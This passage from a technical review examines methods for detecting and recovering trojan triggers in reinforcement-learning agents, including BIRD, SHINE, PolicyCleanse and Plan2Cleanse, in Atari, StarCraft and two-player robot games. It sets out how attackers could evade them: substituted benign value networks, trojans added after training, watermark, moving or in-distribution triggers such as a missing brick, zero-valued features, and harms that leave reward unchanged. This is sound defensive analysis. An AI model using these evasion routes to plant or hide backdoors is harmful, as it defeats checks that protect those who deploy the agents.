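| Recovered and clean play | 5.961 | 2.537 | 14.772 | 4.367 |

In the ant race, the L1 distance to the planted sequence is 20% smaller for the recovered sequences than for clean play. In the humanoid race, it is about 30% smaller. These differences are large compared with the spread of the measurements, so they are probably real. Chen, Chin and colleagues conclude that the recovered triggers closely match the planted ones.

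That conclusion needs a comparison with random sequences, which they do not report, but we can estimate one. The sizes of the distances suggest that they are averages per step, summed over the ant's 8 joints or the humanoid's 17. If so, the recovered value differs from the planted one by an average of 0.56 per joint for ants and 0.52 for humanoids. If each control runs from −1 to 1, a uniformly random value lies at an average distance of (1 + p²)/2 from a planted value p, which is 0.5 when p = 0 and rises to 1 at either limit. Random sequences would therefore produce the reported L1 distances if the planted values were typically about 0.36 for ants and 0.20 for humanoids, which is plausible for a trigger that bends only one limb.

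Under the same assumptions, random sequences would be at L2 distances of about 1.89 and 2.51 from the planted trigger, almost exactly the distances reported for the recovered sequences. So the recovered sequences may be no closer to the trigger than random ones. Clean play could be further away simply because a running agent moves its joints harder.

Another of their measures suggests that the planted triggers in this comparison were simple. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches two sequences in time to find their best alignment before measuring the distance between them. For both ants and humanoids, the DTW distances from the planted sequence match the L2 distances to three decimal places. This would happen if the planted trigger held the same action at every step, because stretching a constant sequence changes nothing. If so, the comparison has the same limitation as SHINE's test with standing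 still, and neither shows that a method can recover moves in the right order.

The recovered sequences appear to activate the planted trojan. The same search finds nothing on clean policies, so the falls are not weaknesses that any agent would have. This is much stronger evidence that the search recovers the planted failure than that it recovers the planted sequence.

A defender may still be able to use such a sequence. Plan2Cleanse replans the agent's action whenever the opponent's move lies in a region that the search marked as dangerous. With the trigger present, replanning raised the trojaned humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after repair by PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse did better in the ant race, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

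Chen, Chin and colleagues argue that successful repair shows that the marked regions contain the trigger. The humanoid result does not establish this, because a clean agent won only 47.0% of its games under the same conditions. Planning ahead seems to have improved the agent's play by more than removing the trojan would. Running the planner at randomly chosen moments would show how much the marked regions contribute.

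### Robots without an opponent

All of the robot-control results above come from two-player games. Chen, Chin and colleagues searched for sequences in only one other setting, the phone network, where the trigger also comes from another participant whose behaviour the defender can simulate. A robot working alone has no opponent whose behaviour the defender can search, so its trigger would have to come from its surroundings, its sensor readings or its own movements.

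Attacks on single-agent continuous control exist, but their triggers may be much simpler than a sequence. *UNIDOOR* (2025) lists triggers that set one feature of the observation to a particular value. In Pendulum, where the agent applies torque to swing up a rod, setting the third feature to 8 makes it apply maximum torque to the left, and −8 to the right. In Bipedal Walker, setting the first feature to 3.14 produces maximum forward speed. Pendulum has only three features, so a defender could test 100 values of each with 300 candidates. Recovering one of these triggers would be little evidence that a method could recover a ten-step sequence.

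Although its actions are discrete, the cloud scheduling attack by Yu, Liu and colleagues would be a more demanding test because it has a single agent and its trigger exists only across several observations. In principle, a tree search could choose the incoming jobs instead of an opponent's moves, but it would have to carry the policy's memory from node to node, and the defender would need a simulator in which to control the jobs. Many different series satisfy the attacker's conditions, so comparing the planted and recovered values number by number would be misleading. It would be better to check whether the recovered series satisfies those conditions, and whether the agent stops responding when a small change breaks one of them.

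## Assumptions that recovery depends on

Each recovery method relies on a side effect of how attackers usually plant trojans, such as an inflated value estimate, a patch that stays in one corner or a run of lost games. If an attacker plants the trojan differently, that side effect may be missing. The method can then return the wrong pattern or none, and the defender may wrongly conclude that the policy is clean.

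### A value network that learned the false reward

BIRD needs the value network because it searches for a pattern that raises the network's predicted return. The agent uses this network only during training, so whoever supplies the finished policy can leave it out or send a different one. Chen, Guo and colleagues recognise both possibilities, including an attacker who attaches a benign value network to hide the trojan. They discuss extending BIRD to these cases in a supplement, but the main paper gives no results for either.

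BIRD's search would move away from the trigger if it used a benign network. Suppose the ball is rising in a Pong frame, and an accurate network predicts a return of 2.5 for "up", 2.4 for staying put and 2.3 for "down". Without a pattern, the agent moves up and the score is 2.5. With a targeted trigger that makes the agent choose "down" 99% of the time, the score is 2.30, which is lower than with no pattern. If false rewards had raised the prediction for "down" by 1, the same trigger would have scored about 3.3.

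In most frames, forcing a well-trained agent to make a different move lowers the score, because the agent already chooses the move with the highest predicted return. A benign network was not trained on the patch, so its output might drift when the patch appears, but nothing in its training would make the output rise consistently.

A defender could not expose the substitution by comparing the network's predictions with the agent's actual returns in clean play, because a poisoned network also predicts those returns accurately. A replacement trained on clean play would be just as benign.

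SHINE mostly avoids this problem by explaining the policy's actions directly, but its StarCraft tests are a partial exception. For the COMA team, Yuan and colleagues explained the global Q function, which COMA uses during training to evaluate the team's actions. An attacker could withhold or replace that network too. For the QMIX team, they explained the agents' own Q functions, which the agents use to choose their actions.

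### Trojans planted without false rewards

Even the original value network doesn't help BIRD if the attacker never falsified a reward. If the attacker alters only the finished policy, the value network is already benign and the attacker doesn't need to substitute another. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, report that a trojan added after training, without poisoned rewards, evaded both BIRD and SHINE. The lack of false rewards would explain why BIRD failed, but SHINE's failure must have another cause.

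The two-player agents of Wang, Javed and colleagues also learned without false rewards. They learned by imitation, and BIRD still repaired them fairly well. The table gives their win rates.

| Game | No trigger, untreated | Trigger, untreated | Trigger, after clean retraining | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
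| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

BIRD restored between 76% and 83% of the win rate lost to the trigger. The main paper does not explain where the value networks for these agents came from. If they learned only from true rewards, the repair worked even though BIRD had no inflated prediction to find.

The ablation in You-Shall-Not-Pass partly supports this reading. Retraining on the recovered pattern without resetting any neurons raised the win rate from 16.5% to 29.5%, and the reset added another 17.2 percentage points. More than half of the improvement thus depended on the reset, which Chen, Guo and colleagues designed to tolerate an inaccurate trigger. BIRD's repairs may work on some trojans planted without false rewards, but those repairs are poor evidence that it recovered the trigger.

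In PolicyCleanse, Guo, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the trojan through imitation. Their defender uses only the observations, transitions and true rewards that the environment provides, so the method does not need false rewards.

### Small, compact and fixed triggers

Neural Cleanse, BIRD and SHINE all favour small triggers, and BIRD also favours solid ones, but an attacker doesn't have to use a small or solid trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues leave watermarks, which are patterns spread across a whole image, to future work, as do Yuan and colleagues. SHINE's filter would discard a watermark even if the mask recovered it perfectly, because a pattern that alters every pixel far exceeds the filter's 5% limit.

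Both groups also assume that the policy contains a single trojan. Suppose instead that a policy responds to a white patch in either of two corners of a black screen, and each patch appears in half of the steps SHINE selects. If the mask keeps both corners, the recovered trigger has a brightness of 0.5 in each. A frame with one patch differs from this average by 0.5 in both corners, and so does a frame with neither. SHINE therefore cannot distinguish triggered frames from clean ones during retraining, even though the mask includes both trigger locations.

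A moving trigger would be hard for SHINE's single shared mask to follow. The table compares the two groups' weak attempts to build one.

| Test | Game | Version | Drop in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Space Invaders | Untargeted | 12% (580 to 510) |
| BIRD | Space Invaders | Targeted | 23% (580 to 445) |
| SHINE | Pong | Untargeted | 1.2% |
| SHINE | Pong | Targeted | 30.3% |

The targeted versions partly succeeded. A 30.3% drop would lower a Pong agent's score from 0.680 to 0.47. If each episode ended at the first point, the agent would win about 74% of points, down from 84%. A loss of this size might satisfy an attacker in some applications, and BIRD's return-drop test would miss it. Even with the exact trigger, φ divided by the clean score would be only −0.23 in the targeted Space Invaders test.

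These attempts are weak evidence that moving triggers are impractical. Each group tried one game, and Yuan and colleagues used a training method that Kiourti and colleagues had developed for fixed patches. Both groups say they tuned the attack carefully, but neither main paper lists the settings they tried. Both were also developing defences, so they had limited time to spend on the attack, and its failure removed an objection to their method. An attacker can keep trying for much longer and needs only one policy that works. Most Atari policies use convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the screen, so nothing obvious in their design prevents them from recognising a patch in several places.

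A later test suggests that the difficulty isn't fundamental. Yu and colleagues moved a patch through the four corners of the screen, and it did enough damage for them to compare how much of that damage each defence reversed. However, the patch followed a fixed order, so it was more predictable than one that could appear anywhere.

Chen, Guo and colleagues expect BIRD's state-dependent patterns to handle a stronger moving trigger, and Yuan and colleagues would use separate masks, but neither group had such a trigger to test on. During retraining, Yuan and colleagues would also slide the recovered patch across every frame to check whether it is present. Any area of the same plain shade would match, and each false match would remove a clean frame from the set used to preserve the agent's normal play.

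Attackers might also target the explanation. Yuan and colleagues found only one published attack on explanations of reinforcement learning agents. It targets gradient-based saliency maps and does not directly apply to SHINE. They expect an attack on SHINE to take considerable effort, because it would have to distort the explanation while keeping the trojan effective, and they leave the question to future work.

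### Triggers made of ordinary game elements

A white square in the corner of the screen is easy to recognise as foreign once found. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis studied triggers within the normal distribution of observations, which combine ordinary elements in an arrangement that almost never occurs. In Breakout, they used a missing tile in the wall of bricks, a gap that looks like something the game could display but that its mechanics would not produce in practice.

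They tested this trigger against Provable Defense, the filter by Bharti and colleagues. The filter records clean frames, finds the main directions in which they vary, and removes everything else from each new observation. If the columns of E are those directions and we measure frames from their average, the filter turns a frame s with a trigger δ into

EEᵀ(s + δ) = EEᵀs + EEᵀδ.

The corner pixels hardly change in clean play, so the directions in E barely involve them. For a white square in the corner, EEᵀδ is therefore close to zero, and the filter erases the square. Tiles often disappear in clean play, so E has to include changes to their pixels. When the trigger is a missing tile, EEᵀδ is close to δ, and the filter leaves the trigger in place.

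The results matched this explanation. The filter restored the agent's performance with the white square but did not improve it with the missing tile, however many clean samples it used. Changing the number of directions made little difference, apart from a slight improvement above 25,000. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis also report that the filter took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

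A missing tile would cause problems for both BIRD and SHINE, although this experiment doesn't show that either would fail, because Provable Defense does not recover triggers. BIRD can represent the gap as a small dark patch, and the size penalty would not exclude it. But real gaps help a Breakout player get the ball behind the wall, so a clean value network could predict a high return for some of them, and BIRD would have to distinguish those from the planted gap.

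SHINE could highlight the wrong pixels when the trigger is a gap in Breakout's wall of bricks. It turns every dropped pixel black, the same colour as the background, so the gap is visible only if the mask keeps the bricks around it. The recovered trigger might then consist of several intact bricks, which would score badly on fidelity even though the explanation was reasonable. The screening in Plan2Cleanse might do better because inpainting could replace the gap with brick colours, although it would also alter the real bricks in the same cell.

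Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis developed their neuron-activity classifier for such triggers but tested it in a grid world, not Breakout, so it is unclear whether it would catch the missing tile. In the grid world, extra lava squares formed a cross with the main river of lava, and the attacker gave this trigger a reward similar to the real goal's. Many neurons still responded differently to the trigger and the goal.

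That choice of reward would also affect BIRD. If the trigger and the goal bring similar rewards, a search for a high predicted return could find a picture of the goal instead of the trigger. BIRD's return-drop test might then fail to flag the policy as trojaned, because a false goal would not necessarily lead the agent into lava.

### Features that are already zero

SHINE can miss a black trigger because its mask turns dropped pixels black. Other fill values have the same weakness, as the masked value of feature j with a general fill value bⱼ shows:

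s̃ⱼ = mⱼsⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)bⱼ.

The effect of the mask entry on the policy's log-probability is then

∂ log π / ∂mⱼ = (sⱼ − bⱼ) × ∂ log π / ∂s̃ⱼ.

SHINE uses a fill value of bⱼ = 0. For a black pixel, sⱼ is also 0, so the right side is zero however strongly the policy responds to that pixel. Only the penalty on kept features then influences the search, and it favors dropping the pixel. Any other fill creates the same problem for different pixels. If the fill uses average pixel values, for example, the mask cannot detect a trigger made of average pixels.

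Yuan and colleagues repaired Pong agents well against both black and average-pixel triggers by replacing the trigger with blurred average pixels during retraining. In the clean environment, the repaired agents scored 0.731 and 0.732, almost the same as the 0.734 for the default trigger.

One possible reason for the good scores is that SHINE's code rescales the pixels before masking, so black is no longer stored as zero. A defender can avoid relying on such details by learning one mask with a black fill and another with a white fill, then keeping the features that either mask selects, since no pixel can match both fills.

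Robot observations can have the same problem. When an opponent stands still, its joint velocities are close to zero, so zeroing them provides little signal and the trigger has to be identified from positions. SHINE repaired the agents well in its two-player tests, where the trigger was the opponent standing still, so either the positions were informative enough or rescaling had moved the velocities away from zero.

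### Clean environments and triggered episodes

BIRD needs a test environment that the attacker has not poisoned. If the trigger sometimes appears during the test, the agent's baseline return is already low, so showing the trigger constantly lowers it by less. For example, a Breakout agent might score 298 in clean play and 8 under the trigger, but average only 100 in a partly poisoned test environment. Even the exact trigger, shown all the time, would then give a φ of (8 − 100)/298 ≈ −0.31, and the defender would wrongly judge the policy clean.

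Chen, Guo and colleagues justify requiring such a simulator by describing their defender as someone who checks an agent before deploying it, especially in a critical field. Yuan and colleagues object that once a third party releases the simulator, malicious users can access it too. Downloading it doesn't let an attacker alter the defender's copy, but the objection is stronger when the attacker supplies the simulator, as in Rathbun, Lin and colleagues' work on doctored simulators.

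SHINE avoids this requirement but needs recordings in which the trigger has already made the agent fail. Yuan and colleagues call it a postmortem defence and acknowledge that even one triggered failure could do serious harm in extremely critical applications. They say SHINE can respond rapidly because it works with 20 failed episodes and with triggers that appear in only 10% of steps. But twenty failures would do far more harm on a road than in Pong, and recovery and retraining together take about 17 hours. If the attacker uses the trigger only once, the recording may contain just a few similar frames, which would give SHINE little basis for learning a shared mask that separates the trigger from the rest of the scene.

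If the trigger never appears, Yuan and colleagues consider this a different threat model. SHINE would then explain ordinary losses, and the defender would have no recovered trigger to use against a later attack.

Working without a clean environment also weakens the guarantee that retraining preserves the agent's normal play. Yuan and colleagues prove that

|η(π) − η(π̂)| ≤ C maxₛ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̂(·|s)),

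where π and π̂ are the policies before and after retraining, η is the expected return in the clean environment, and KL measures how far the action probabilities have moved. The maximum covers the clean states that the original policy visits. SHINE has to guess which states are clean by checking for the recovered trigger, and it limits the average change over them instead of the maximum. A wrong trigger can therefore undermine the bound, and so can a large change in a few states. BIRD uses a similar bound but can at least calculate the change in states known to be clean.

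PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse don't need recordings of an attack or a value network to find action sequences, but they must be able to try moves in an environment. Chen, Chin and colleagues note that their search can begin from any intermediate state, so it can find triggers that work only in the middle of a game. To find these triggers, the defender has to start some searches from states where they would work.

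### A drop in the measured return

Most of these methods recognise a trojan by the drop in reward it causes. Yu and colleagues criticise PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE for relying on "reward anomalies", which they say risks missed detections. BIRD's final test depends on a drop in return, and SHINE needs one to pick out failed episodes. Guo, Li and colleagues use a low return to recognise a trigger sequence, as do Chen, Chin and colleagues.

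Yuan and colleagues answer that an attack which does not greatly reduce the agent's reward has failed and is not very valuable to defend against. This is reasonable in Pong, where the reward covers everything that matters, but less convincing for a robot whose reward counts only the parcels it delivers. A trojan could make the robot leave a security door open without reducing its reward. BIRD's φ would then be zero, and SHINE would have no triggered failures to explain. A short search can also miss delayed harm. PolicyCleanse measures the victim's reward for 50 steps after the opponent's moves, so it would miss damage that begins 200 steps later.

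Defenders can replace the reward with a measure of the harm they care about, such as the number of doors left open. SHINE could then explain the episodes with open doors, and Plan2Cleanse could search for moves that leave doors open. This works only for harms defenders have thought to measure.

The table shows which methods depend on each assumption. For Plan2Cleanse, "patches" refers to its Atari screening and "sequences" to its tree search.

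| Assumption | Neural Cleanse | BIRD | SHINE | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value network learned a false reward | No | Yes | No, but uses a Q function for COMA | No | No |
| A patch trigger is small | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not handle patches | Yes, should fit in one cell |
| A patch trigger stays in one place | Yes | Not by design, but lacks a strong test | Yes | Does not handle patches | Yes |
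| The trigger's features are not zero | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The defender has a clean environment | No | Yes | No | Needs an environment with rewards | Needs a simulator |
| The defender has observations containing the trigger | No | No | Yes | No | Patches only |
| The trigger lowers the measured return | No | Yes, for detection | Yes | Yes | Sequences only |
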